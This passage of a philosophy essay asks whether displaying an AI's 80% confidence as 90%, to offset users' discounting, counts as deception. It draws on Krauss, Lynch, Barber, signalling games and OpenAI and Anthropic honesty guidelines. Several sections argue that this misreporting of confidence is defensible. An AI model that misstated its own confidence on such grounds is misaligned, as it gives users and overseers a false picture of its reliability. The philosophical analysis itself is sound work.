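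Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, starts from what makes liars blameworthy. People act on their credences and tend to get what they want when those credences are accurate. A liar makes the hearer's credence less accurate and so exposes the hearer to a risk. Krauss calls the increase in inaccuracy "epistemic damage". A liar who is mistaken about the facts may improve the hearer's beliefs by accident, so Krauss judges liars by the damage they *expect*, calculated from their own credence.

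Krauss doesn't commit himself to a particular scoring rule, but the Brier score makes the calculation easy. A speaker with credence c expects someone with credence b to score c(1 − c) + (b − c)², by the formula given earlier. If the speaker's words move the hearer from b₀ to b₁, then

expected damage = (b₁ − c)² − (b₀ − c)².

So, from the speaker's point of view, moving the hearer's credence further from the speaker's own harms the hearer, and moving it closer helps. This assumes that speakers regard their own credences as the most accurate available, which seems fair, since anyone who thought another credence was more accurate ought to adopt it.

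Krauss uses this idea to attack the usual requirement that liars believe what they say is false. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain may not count as believing that it will. If she says it won't, she exposes her hearer to a smaller risk of the same kind as someone who says so while certain that it will. Saying that only the certain speaker can lie would be like saying that taking less than $100 can't be theft.

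Krauss also describes a speaker who is 51% sure of something and asserts it to a hearer who is at 50%. She knows the hearer will assume she is much surer than she is and will move to 80%. The expected damage is (0.80 − 0.51)² − (0.50 − 0.51)² = 0.084. He thinks she is blameworthy in the same way as a liar, even though she said what she thought was more likely to be true. He therefore replaces the belief requirement with the "worse-off requirement", which says that a speaker lies about a proposition only if she expects the damage to be greater than zero, supposing that the hearer trusts her about it.

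A referee for the journal responded with a counterexample, which Krauss discusses in a footnote. A speaker has a credence of 0.6 in some proposition, and the hearer has a credence of 0.9. The speaker has good reason to think that the hearer's credence won't fall much below 0.6 even if the hearer is told that the proposition is false. So the speaker says it is false, to bring the hearer's credence closer to the speaker's own.

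The expected damage here is negative, so the worse-off requirement implies that the speaker didn't lie, even though they asserted something they thought was probably false. Krauss accepts this. He thinks most people wouldn't call it a lie, because the speaker is trying to make the hearer's credence more accurate and so doesn't intend to deceive. If some readers do feel that it is a lie, he is willing to let his account conflict with their intuition in this one artificial case, because it explains many others.

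The inflated display is the mirror image of this case. The referee's speaker has an overconfident hearer and pushes them down, while the developer has an underconfident user and pushes them up:

| | The referee's speaker | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own credence | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hearer's credence without the untruth | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| What the speaker communicates | "It is false" | "90%" |
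| Hearer's credence afterwards | about 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Expected damage | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The match isn't perfect, because the referee's hearer is at 0.9 before anyone speaks, whereas the user's 0.7 is what they would have believed if the developer had displayed 80%. But the developer does even better if we start from what the user believed before seeing any display. If the user knows nothing about a yes-or-no question, that starting belief is 0.5, and the expected damage of moving them to 0.8 is −0.09.

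The worse-off requirement also supposes that the hearer trusts the speaker, and this favours the developer. The referee's speaker relies on the hearer's resistance, and a hearer who trusted that speaker completely would drop to near-zero confidence and be much worse off, with damage of about 0.27. But a user who starts at 0.5 and accepts the 90% ends up much better off, with damage of −0.08, despite being ten points too confident. So if Krauss is right that the referee's speaker is not lying, it is hard to see how the developer could be lying about the answer.

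The qualification "about the answer" is needed because Krauss considers only damage to the hearer's credence in the proposition the speaker asserted. If a display of 90% asserts something about what the system computed, the damage has to be recalculated for that proposition.

### Can accuracy explain what is wrong with lying?

In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton (2018) argues that the worse-off requirement gives the wrong verdict on simple cases. To put Benton's abstract example in concrete terms, suppose Ann is certain there is milk in the fridge, and Bob is certain there isn't. Ann knows this and tells him there isn't any. Bob was already as wrong as he could be, so Ann doesn't expect to leave him worse off, but she has obviously lied. If Bob had been only 90% sure, the same words would have made him slightly more wrong, and Krauss would allow that they were a lie. It seems absurd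 that such a small difference in Bob's credence could decide whether Ann lied.

Benton's other main example goes in the opposite direction. Ann and Bob are both 80% sure that there is milk. She tells him there is, which raises his confidence to, say, 85%. From Ann's point of view, Bob is now five percentage points too confident, and the expected damage is 0.0025. Krauss offers only a necessary condition for lying, so he doesn't have to say that Ann lied. But he explains the blameworthiness of lying by expected damage, so he seems to have to blame Ann as much as a liar who does equal expected damage, even though she only told Bob something she thought was true.

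These are good objections to an account of lying, but much weaker objections to the claim that the developer doesn't *deceive* anyone about the answer. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a speaker was sincere, but a much better guide to what happened to the hearer's beliefs. When Ann tells Bob that there is no milk, she gives him a further reason to keep a false belief. Carson and Mahon both count that as deception if he would otherwise have given the belief up. The developer isn't reinforcing a false belief about the answer. When Ann sincerely says that there is milk, it would be odd to call her a liar, but not to say that Bob has become a bit overconfident.

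Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, separates the question of whether a statement is a lie from the question of how blameworthy it is as an attempt to deceive. He thinks a definition of lying should first of all fit the cases that people ordinarily call lies, and that Krauss's doesn't. On his own account, speakers lie when they assert something they think is more likely false than true. This violates a norm of sincerity, and the more certain they are that what they say is false, the worse the violation. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, which is a further reason to object to them. Marsili suggests that how blameworthy they are as attempts to deceive depends on the expected damage, though he thinks this measure needs refining to deal with Benton's cases.

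Marsili's account implies that the referee's speaker lies, because the speaker denies a proposition they think is 60% likely to be true. Whether the developer lies depends on what the display asserts. If "90%" just asserts that the answer is right, the developer isn't lying, because they think the answer is 80% likely to be right. If it asserts that the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the developer is lying, because they are certain that this is false. On either reading, the display isn't an attempt to make users' beliefs about the answer less accurate. Someone can therefore consistently hold that the developer lied to users but didn't deceive them about the answer, though a defender of the display may have hoped for more.

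### Misleading signals

Philosophers who study animal signals need an account of deception that works for senders without intentions, such as fireflies. Brian Skyrms gave the best-known one. He calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends such signals systematically and they benefit the sender and harm the receiver. These probabilities need not be conscious credences, so Skyrms can apply the definition even to bacteria.

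Fallis and Lewis agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms's definition of "misleading" is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, so on Skyrms's definition you have been misled. But you have learned something, and your score on Brier's original scale, summed over the three cups, has improved from 0.67 to 0.50.

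Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. There are several ways to measure accuracy, including the Brier score and a logarithmic rule, and philosophers disagree about which is best. But Fallis and Lewis don't need to choose, because looking under the third cup made you more accurate by all the proposed measures.

They also drop the condition that the receiver must end up worse off. People often deceive others to help them, for instance with white lies that spare someone embarrassment. Since a white lie may also help, a defence of the inflated display has to appeal to the accuracy of users' beliefs rather than to the benefit users get. At least on average, the display makes the user's belief more accurate, whereas a white lie makes the hearer's belief about its subject less accurate.

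But judging deception by accuracy gives a strange result in a standard example of animal deception. A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* imitates the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, lures a male and eats him. When the mimicry was new, the signal made males think that a mate was much more likely than a predator. Once signals and responses have settled into an equilibrium, the signal raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion, and rules out only the possibility that neither is nearby. The male's probabilities become more accurate, as yours did with the cups. Fallis and Lewis concluded that the firefly is sneaky but doesn't deceive.

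Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. This is a difficulty for anyone who judges the inflated display only by its effect on the user's credence. If a signal can be deceptive because of its content, even when the receiver's probabilities become more accurate, then a false "90%" might be too. Whether the "90%" is false depends on what it means to the people who read it, which is a separate dispute.

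### Strict standards for AI and smaller errors

A developer might pass a test for deception written for people or animals but fail one written for AI. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people usually apply to each other. He proposes that a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This definition doesn't mention intentions, so it can be applied without working out whether an AI has any.

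A user in good conditions for judging the answer would presumably know the system's record, and so would believe that the answer is 80% likely to be right. The inflated display brings users to exactly this belief. The calibrated display moves an ignorant user in the right direction, from 50% to 70%, but leaves them ten points short. So on the question of whether the answer is right, neither display is deceptive, and the inflated one gets users closer to what they would believe if they were better informed. (On the question of what the system computed, the inflated display fails the test.)

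In practice the adjustment will rarely be perfect, and users may end up at 77% or 84% instead of 80%. A developer who foresees this aims at a belief that is still slightly wrong. Pruss (2023), in *Defining deceit*, gives a reason to think this needn't be deceit. In his example, Alice believes that Bob is to blame for some terrible act. You know that he never did it, but you have no hope of convincing her. You think you can at least show her that her evidence supports only the claim that Bob did it innocently. If you succeed, Alice will have a belief that you intended her to have and know is false. Pruss thinks you haven't deceived her, because you replaced a large error with a smaller one and did nothing underhanded.

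The display resembles this case in its result but less so in its method. You show Alice something true about her evidence, whereas the developer gives users a figure that the system didn't compute. Pruss also says that your plan would still work if Alice knew what you really think about Bob. It is less clear that the developer's plan would still work if users knew the real figure. A user who learned that the system computed 80% might stop taking ten points off, which would be fine, or might start taking off twenty. Pruss suggests adding underhandedness to the definition of deceit, but admits that he doesn't know exactly what it is. His example supports the claim that aiming at a smaller error isn't enough for deceit, but someone could still say that the developer's method was underhanded.

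### The one answer in five that is wrong

So far the defence has relied on averages and expectations. But on the one answer in five that is wrong, the inflated display worsens the user's Brier score from 0.49 to 0.64.

Over a thousand answers, the display improves the score by 0.05 on each of the 800 right ones, for a total of 40, and worsens it by 0.15 on each of the 200 wrong ones, for a total of 30. The score improves overall, but that may seem little comfort to someone with a wrong answer. When there are only two possibilities, right and wrong, Skyrms agrees with Fallis and Lewis that a signal misleads whenever it lowers the probability of the true possibility. So both definitions imply that the inflated display misleads the user about every wrong answer.

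But the calibrated display does this too. If an ignorant user starts at 50%, a display of 80% moves them to 70%, and when the answer is wrong their score worsens from 0.25 to 0.49. Any forecast that is useful and sometimes wrong will occasionally move people away from the truth. We don't accuse a weather forecaster of deceiving us when she gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry. So being moved further from the truth on a single occasion doesn't show that someone deceived you.

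A critic can reply that the forecaster at least reported her real opinion. Of the user's score of 0.64, bad luck would have produced 0.49 anyway, and the developer's decision to change the number added the other 0.15. Suppose that a user double-checks any answer they think is less than 75% likely to be right. They would have checked this answer and found the mistake if the display had been calibrated. Because it was inflated, they didn't check, and they may well feel that the developer is responsible.

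The defender can say that 75% was the user's own standard. An answer that is 80% likely to be right meets it, so a user who checks such answers is checking more than their own standard requires. They might sometimes be glad they checked, but the same would be true of answers they correctly believed were 80% likely to be right.

Krauss's measure supports the defender here, because it uses the damage the developer expects from each individual answer, not an average over users. The developer's credence is 0.8 for each of the thousand answers, including the 200 that turn out to be wrong, so the expected damage is −0.01 each time. Tarsney's test has a similar consequence. Unless semi-ideal conditions include knowing which answers are wrong, a well-informed user would be 80% confident in those answers too, and the inflated display moves users towards that level of confidence.

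Other definitions apply to a general practice. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as "systematically" causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. An isolated error doesn't meet this definition. Nor does an adjustment meant to make users' beliefs about answers more accurate, though a company that inflated the confidence figure to get people to use its product more would have a different purpose.

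A practice that makes people better informed on average can still involve deception, as one of Fallis and Lewis's own examples shows. They imagine a species in which females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. Each female signals her type to a male before they mate. Aquatic females always signal correctly, while the other two types signal correctly 7 times in 9 and imitate each other the rest of the time. When a male receives the terrestrial signal, there is therefore a 7/9 chance that the female is terrestrial and a 2/9 chance that she is amphibious.

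These signals are very informative on average, improving the male's score on Brier's original scale from 0.67 to 0.23. But when an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male's probability for the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and his score worsens from 0.67 to 1.21. Fallis and Lewis count this signal as deceptive, even though all the other signals are useful, because it is misleading and the females benefit in a way that makes it no accident.

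The amphibious female's signal depends on which type she really is, and in Fallis and Lewis's models the sender always observes the true state of the world. The developer, by contrast, doesn't know which of the thousand answers are wrong, and so can't tell when the display will mislead. I think the right test is whether the developer could have expected, given what they knew about this answer, that the display would make the user's belief less accurate. This test applies whether we call it judging the case or judging the policy.

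A developer who does know more can't use the same defence. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time overall but only 60% on tax law, and the developer knows this but still displays 90% on tax questions. Users believe 80%, whereas a display of 80% would have led them to believe 70%. The expected damage is (0.8 − 0.6)² − (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.03. The display's improvement of people's beliefs about everything else doesn't change this.

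The constant display that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested raises the same problem. It amounted to showing 97.5% confidence on every question, and it improved people's answers on average. But suppose the AI's calibrated confidence on a question was 60%. If users take ten points off whatever they see, this display leaves them at 87.5%, while a calibrated one would have left them at 50%. The constant display therefore raises their expected squared error by 0.275² − 0.1², or about 0.07. Someone who thinks deception requires a false belief can defend the developer who turns 80% into 90%, but by the same reasoning should say that a display like this one misleads users about the hard questions, and that a developer who knows about this effect misleads them deliberately.

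## The view that the display deceives users about the AI's own confidence

In *Deception and the Nature of Truth*, Lynch describes a forged letter that leaves its reader with a true belief. You think Guinevere hates you, but she is in love with you. Someone writes you a love letter in her name, and you change your mind. You are now right about her feelings but wrong about who wrote the letter. Lynch thinks the forger has deceived you only about who wrote it.

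Someone who thinks the inflated display is deceptive can accept that it brought the trusting user's belief about the answer closer to the truth, and still object that the user has a false belief about the AI's confidence.

### Whose estimate is the 90%?

One objection is that engineers routinely change a network's numbers. If an image classifier is right 80% of the time when its raw output is 90%, ordinary recalibration changes the 90% to 80% before anyone sees it. A user who thinks the raw output was 80% is then mistaken, but hardly anyone would call this deception. So a display isn't deceptive merely because its number differs from another number inside the system.

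The complaint works better if it is about estimates. The recalibrated 80% is the system's best estimate of its chance of being right, once the engineers have corrected for its record. The inflated 90% is nobody's estimate. The AI computed 80%, and the developer agrees with that figure but chose to display 90% because of how people would react. So a user who takes the displayed confidence to be the system's best estimate is mistaken about the inflated display but not the recalibrated one. A user who sees the word "confidence" has no reason to expect a number calculated to make them believe 80%, even if the developer describes adding ten points as just one more step in the computation.

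Some users may see a high number and feel fairly sure of the answer without having an opinion about the system's estimate. But people believe many things they have never thought about, such as that there is no elephant in their kitchen. If a user would say "90%" without hesitation when asked how sure the AI was, it seems fair to say that they already believed it. If they would say "no idea, it just looked high", the display hasn't given them a false belief about the AI's confidence.

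The display's wording probably matters. "The AI is 90% confident" describes the AI, but "90% chance" doesn't have to. An experimenter could easily test how people read a display by asking participants, after some of the questions, what the AI's own estimate was.

### Does the developer intend the false belief?

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally. A defender of the display can reply that the developer only wants people to rely on the answer to the right degree and doesn't care what they think happened inside the system, so a false belief about the AI's confidence is a side effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues' method fits this description, since they searched for the best display without reference to what people thought the AI had computed.

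But with the trusting user, the display depends on the false belief. This user reaches 80% by subtracting ten points from what they think the system estimated, and would reach only 70% if they knew the real estimate. Someone who intends a result usually also intends the steps they know it requires. A forger may care only about the money, but he still intends the bank to believe that the signature is genuine.

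By Ward and colleagues' test, the developer also intends users to have the false belief. On this test, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect already been secured. Suppose trusting users had already heard from another source that the system's estimate was 90%. They would already be 80% confident in the answer, so the developer would have no reason to inflate the displayed confidence.

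The conclusion is different for users who respond to the size of the number without thinking about where it came from. Even if they had already heard that the estimate was 90%, they would rely more on the answer only after seeing a large number next to it, so the developer would still have to display one. If these users also come to believe that the AI was 90% confident, that belief is a by-product of the display.

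The experiments don't show which kind of user is more common, but a strong push explains the constant display's success on the Art task at least as well as users reasoning about the AI's estimate does. A developer who found a good display by trial and error might not know how it works, and would then be hard to accuse of intending a false belief. That defense isn't available to a developer who knows that users are correcting for what they see as the AI's overconfidence.

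A false belief about the AI's own confidence can do harm because people use such beliefs for more than judging the answer in front of them. Suppose the user tells a colleague that the AI was 90% sure. A colleague who takes the figure at face value will be ten points too confident, which is as far from the truth as the user would have been with the honest display. Or suppose the user is choosing between this AI and a rival that displays 85% and is right 85% of the time. The user takes ten points off each figure, expects the rival to be right 75% of the time and this AI 80%, and so picks the less accurate one.

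### Deception without a false belief

The argument so far works only if users have a false belief about the AI's confidence, but Lynch's account of deception doesn't require one. He describes a shell game in which a con man hides a penny under one of three shells, moves them around, and distracts you so that you lose track of the right one. You may have no false belief about where the penny is, and just guess because you're confused. Lynch thinks the con man has still deceived you, because he made you miss the truth.

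Lynch therefore proposes that X deceives Y about something only if X wilfully causes Y to fail to believe the truth about it. He needs this only as a necessary condition, but he thinks there are good reasons to treat it as sufficient too. He sums up deception as "willful ignorance".

This includes some users whom the traditional definition leaves out. A user who sees 90% might wonder whether somebody has raised the figure and end up with no idea what the system estimated. That user has no false belief about the estimate, but if they would have accepted a display of 80%, the system's actual estimate, the inflated display has kept them from forming a true one. A user who would never have formed a view about the estimate, whatever the display showed, hasn't lost anything.

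Lynch's condition, unlike Chisholm and Feehan's definition, doesn't count against the honest display, because it requires the deceiver to *cause* the failure. A developer who truthfully shows 80% doesn't cause anyone to subtract ten points.

Lynch also doesn't require a conscious intention. He counts an action as wilful if it results from a motivating reason, even one the person isn't aware of. This requirement is meant to exclude people who mislead others by accident. He doesn't discuss side effects that someone foresees but doesn't want. Still, a developer who knows that the display hides the system's estimate can't plausibly call that an accident.

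More users are likely to have another false belief, that nobody changed the number to influence them. Even someone who has never wondered what the system computed may assume this, and the inflated display makes it false. Lynch describes a similar case, in which a man tries to protect his friend the butler by saying that the butler was in Hawaii at the time of a murder. The man thinks this is false, but it happens to be true. His listener believes him and is not deceived about the butler, but also thinks the man is sincere. Lynch says that every undetected lie deceives its hearer in this way.

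Lynch thinks people care about not being deceived even when they will never find out. He imagines a choice between your present life and one that would feel exactly the same but in which your lover and some of your friends secretly despise you. Nearly everyone would choose the first. The example shows that undetected deception can be bad. But love and friendship matter far more to people than a computer program's estimates, so it doesn't show that deceiving users about an AI's confidence is very bad.

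The linguist Dariusz Galasiński goes further than Lynch. Daniel Sokol's *Dissecting "Deception"* (2006), in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, discusses his definition, on which someone deceives by manipulating the truth and falsity of information to produce a belief, even a true one. By this definition, saying something false to lead a person to a true belief is still deception. If the displayed 90% is false, the developer deceives users even about the answer, whatever they think the system computed.

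This definition makes it easy for a critic to call the display deceptive, but it also implies that Augustine's man deceives the distrustful traveller about the robbers by leading him to the truth about them. Lynch's approach explains why the case feels deceptive without implying this. The traveller ends up with a true belief about the robbers, but he wrongly thinks the man was trying to lure him onto the road. A critic of the display can likewise point to users' false belief about the AI's confidence without having to call a true belief a deception.

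### Measuring an insincere percentage

A person can also object to the display without claiming that anyone was deceived. The developer presented the AI as 90% confident when neither the AI nor the developer was, and this is insincere whatever users believe.

Jung's *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes a way of measuring this. Jung argues that assertion, like belief, comes in degrees. "I think the shop is open" commits a speaker to less than "the shop is open", and "I swear the shop is open" commits them to more. Jung defines the degree of a lie as the difference between the degree of the assertion and the degree of the belief, whereas on the usual definition a statement either is a lie or isn't.

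Suppose that a display of 90% asserts the answer to a degree of 0.9. The developer believes it to a degree of 0.8, so the degree of the lie is 0.1. The user's reaction plays no part in this, whereas Krauss's expected damage depends on where the user's credence ends up. For users who take ten points off whatever they see, the two measures give very different results:

| Display | User believes | Degree of the lie (Jung) | Expected damage compared with displaying 80% (Krauss) |
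|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.2 | 0 |

The 90% display is the best of the three by Krauss's measure, and claiming complete certainty is no worse than showing the true figure. But only the true figure is entirely sincere by Jung's measure.

Jung objects that Krauss's account excludes bald-faced lies. If a boy with chocolate on his face says he hasn't touched the cake, nobody is worse informed, but most people would say he lied. Someone who agrees that he lied has a reason to judge sincerity separately from the effect on the hearer, and can then call the developer insincere even though users benefit.

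The figure of 0.1 assumes that displaying 90% is a slightly hesitant assertion that the answer is right. The display could instead be an unhesitating assertion that the AI's estimate is 90%. The developer gives that claim no credence, so the gap would be 1. On that reading, displaying 81% would be as much a lie as displaying 100%, which seems wrong. On the first reading, the gaps for those two displays are 0.01 and 0.2, which fits better with the idea that some lies are bigger than others.

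Jung's proposal is also hard to apply to plain statements, which give no percentage. Suppose a chatbot states an answer plainly when it is 80% sure. If a plain statement has a strength of 1, the gap is 0.2, twice that of the inflated display. Since people are hardly ever completely certain, as Jung points out, nearly everything they say would then be a bit of a lie. A plain statement presumably has a strength somewhat below 1, but it isn't clear how much below. The proposal works best for comparing displays that all contain a number, as the ones in dispute here do.

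### Barber on dishonesty

Jung's measure doesn't explain why insincerity would be wrong when it does no harm, but Barber (2019) offers an explanation in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*. He defines lying as saying something one knows to be untrue, and communicative dishonesty as *expressing* such a thing, whether by saying it or hinting at it. Neither requires an intention to make anyone believe the untruth. In one of Barber's examples, you tell someone who doubts everything you say that you are a lighthouse keeper, just for fun. You know he won't believe you, but it is natural to say that you lied.

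On Barber's definition, the display is dishonest if it expresses that the AI is 90% confident and the developer knows that it isn't, even if the developer never intended users to end up 90% confident.

Barber has to distinguish expressing a falsehood from causing someone to believe one. Suppose you want your neighbour to think there are foxes in the area. You could tell her you saw some last night, or you could secretly scatter her rubbish over the lawn. Both are attempts to deceive her, but only the first expresses anything. Barber's test is whether the act is of a kind that a person performs if and only if they intend others to recognise that they are performing it. Promising and asking the time pass this test, but kicking doesn't. Telling your neighbour about the foxes passes because you want her to recognise that you are making a claim, whereas you don't want her to recognise that you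 scattered the rubbish.

A percentage labelled "confidence" clearly tells users something, because the developer wants them to recognise it as a statement of how confident the AI is. A developer could instead leave the figure at 80% but print the answer in large bold type to get people to rely on it more. This might have the same effect, and someone might object to it on other grounds, but it doesn't express anything false.

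Another of Barber's examples counts against a defence the developer might offer, that they really expressed 80% because that is what users end up believing. P is convinced that all philosophers are obnoxious. Q wants P to stay away from a party, and says truthfully that the host is a charming philosopher. P concludes that the host is obnoxious and stays at home. Barber thinks that Q tried to deceive P but wasn't dishonest, because Q expressed only that the host was charming and P reached the false conclusion "under his own steam". The trusting user also reaches 80% under their own steam, by subtracting ten points from what they take to be the AI's claim. If Q was honest even though P ended up with a false belief, then giving users a true belief doesn't make the developer's false display honest.

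Barber thinks dishonesty is wrong because it abuses a shared practice. Suppose I want a bicycle that you rarely ride. Taking it at night might have the same result as asking for it, but theft breaks the rule that property changes hands only with permission, and ownership couldn't exist without that rule. Communication similarly relies on people taking each other's statements to be honest. A single undiscovered lie does this practice no obvious damage. Barber recognises this problem but says it arises for any system of rules that can survive secret violations. He therefore describes dishonesty as abusing the practice rather than harming it.

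Inflating confidence displays may also cause harm. Users who subtract ten points from an honest display are making a mistake, and they could discover it by checking the answers, since those marked 80% would be right 80% of the time. If developers inflate the figures by ten points, the same users will find that answers marked 90% are right 80% of the time, and conclude that they were correct to subtract ten points. A developer who then displays an honest 80% will be at a disadvantage, because users will have good reason to read it as 70%.

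This is a good argument that the display is dishonest, but dishonesty in Barber's sense is not the same as deception. Someone who makes this argument can drop the claim that users were deceived and still say that the developer did something wrong.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both ask the models to be honest about their own uncertainty. In its October 2026 post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about "what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that computes 80% and reports 90% isn't being truthful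 about how uncertain it is.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version of the Spec, in which "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. A chatbot that leaves out its confidence fails to express uncertainty, but one that gives a false figure seems much closer to lying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Both versions describe aims, however, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

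In the constitution for its Claude models, as the text stood in June 2026, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It makes no exception for users who discount what they read. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to tell falsehoods that would do someone good, even white lies such as saying that it loves a gift it dislikes.

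Anthropic also wants Claude never to try to create "false impressions of itself or the world". If Claude reported 90% confidence when it was 80% confident, a trusting user would have a more accurate impression of the world but a false impression of Claude. The rule forbids trying to create either kind of false impression.

Anthropic's constitution defines deception in a way that is more favourable to the developer, as attempting to create false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Users who know they tend to discount an AI's confidence might consent to a display that corrects for this. If so, the inflated display wouldn't be deception under this definition, though it would still convey more confidence than Claude has.

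Anthropic applies these rules only to Claude's own sincere assertions. If Claude reports 80% and another company's software changes it to 90% before the user sees it, Claude has kept to the rules and the other company has misreported the figure. The rules also don't cover what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of Claude's views, such as a one-sided persuasive essay that a user asks for. An inflated figure isn't performative if the user thinks it is Claude's real confidence.

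The word "conveying" is still open to some argument. If users reliably read a displayed 90% as an 80% chance that the answer is right, a developer could claim that displaying 90% conveys exactly Claude's 80% confidence, and that displaying an honest 80% would convey too little.

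## The view that a number means what its readers take it to mean

Whether a display of "90%" can convey 80% confidence depends on how signals get their meaning. A red traffic light means "stop" only because drivers stop at it and the people who run the lights rely on them to stop. If the numbers on an AI's display work the same way, "90%" means whatever its readers reliably learn from it. On this view, a developer who shows "90%" for answers that are 80% likely to be right tells users nothing false if they read it as 80%. This goes further than saying that the display improves users' beliefs about the answer, because it denies that the number was false.

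### Meaning in signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms has since developed them. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. She sees the weather and says "rain" or "sunshine", and he decides whether to bring an umbrella. Both are better off if he makes the right choice.

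The words can start out meaningless. Skyrms and Barrett describe a learning process in which a sender chooses signals by drawing balls from urns, and a receiver chooses acts in the same way. Whenever the act suits the state of the world, each adds another ball like the one they drew. They begin by choosing at random, but with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, they are certain to end up with a reliable signal for each state. Chance determines which signal goes with which state.

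Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones, but displays its confidence as "90%" on the easy ones and "70%" on the hard ones. A user who finds out afterwards which answers were right will learn to expect 80% of the answers marked "90%" to be right, and 60% of those marked "70%".

Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by how much the signal changes the state's probability. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, gives the formula as

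log₂ P(state | signal) − log₂ P(state).

Before the user sees a display, the answer has a 70% chance of being right. When the display shows "90%", the chance is 80%. So the display carries log₂(0.8/0.7) = 0.19 bits in favour of "right" and log₂(0.2/0.3) = −0.58 bits in favour of "wrong". This calculation doesn't use the number on the screen. If the developer replaced "90%" with a green dot and "70%" with an amber one, the dots would carry the same information.

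The formula depends on when the developer uses a number, not on what users believe when they see it. In equilibrium, users' beliefs match the developer's use of the number. This is also true of the inflated display in the running example, where answers marked 90% are right 80% of the time and users believe 80%. But under the calibrated display, answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time and users believe only 70%. A defender of the inflated display can therefore say that it is the only one of the two that users understand correctly.

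The defender needs both parts of this match, the developer's use of a number and the readers' understanding of it. If a number's meaning depended only on when the developer used it, no display could be false. If a system showed "99%" for coin tosses, for example, "99%" would just mean 50%.

### Sender and receiver as joint managers of a channel

Martínez thinks philosophers pay too much attention to individual signals. A sender turns states into signals and a receiver turns signals into acts, so together they form a communication channel, like an encoder and decoder. They care about how well the whole channel matches acts to states. Because their interests may differ, Martínez measures distortion separately for each, as how far their payoff falls short of the best possible one.

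He applies this to a game that Skyrms used to illustrate deception. There are three equally likely states, and each cell gives the sender's payoff followed by the receiver's:

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In states 1 and 2, the sender wants the receiver to choose act 3, while the receiver would rather know the state and choose the act with a payoff of 10. As one compromise, the sender can signal so that the receiver chooses act 3 in 70% of cases in state 1 and 30% in state 2, and otherwise chooses the receiver's own best act. The sender then averages 7.3 and the receiver 9.3, each halfway between the best and worst that player could get from any efficient arrangement.

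But suppose the sender sends the signal for act 3 in state 2. The receiver's probability for state 2 falls from 33% to 30%, and the sender gets 10 instead of 2. The signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition because it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state to the sender's advantage. Martínez finds it awkward to say that the sender is manipulating the receiver when the arrangement is as fair as possible.

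This helps the developer less than it might seem. Martínez contests only the hostile description of what the sender is doing, not Skyrms's definition of deception. His fair compromise is also not an equilibrium, so at least one player would gain by departing from it, and the players would need an agreement or an impartial designer to keep it going. The developer could perhaps claim to be an impartial designer, but the users haven't agreed to anything.

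A forum post on the paper, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, gives an example of where this reasoning leads. During a shortage, a public health agency advises people not to buy face masks, so that doctors will have enough. The advice is dishonest as a report on how to avoid disease, but it may be an excellent way of matching people's acts to the state of the world. A commenter adds that the agency would lose credibility, and with it some influence over how people respond to its next message. The post accepts Martínez's reasoning but still distinguishes signals designed to reflect the world from signals designed to control what other people do. The inflated display is hard to classify this way, because the developer chose the number for its effect on people, but that effect was to make their beliefs more accurate.

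### Exaggeration that everyone expects

Economists have studied situations in which nearly everyone exaggerates and nobody is systematically deceived. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher. Each message has a literal meaning, such as "my number is 0.6", and bigger lies carry bigger penalties for the sender. In equilibrium, the sender almost always claims a number higher than the true one, and the receiver expects this and adjusts. A truthful sender would do badly because the receiver would adjust that number down too and underestimate it. Kartik suggests that stock analysts behave like this when their firms do business with the companies they rate.

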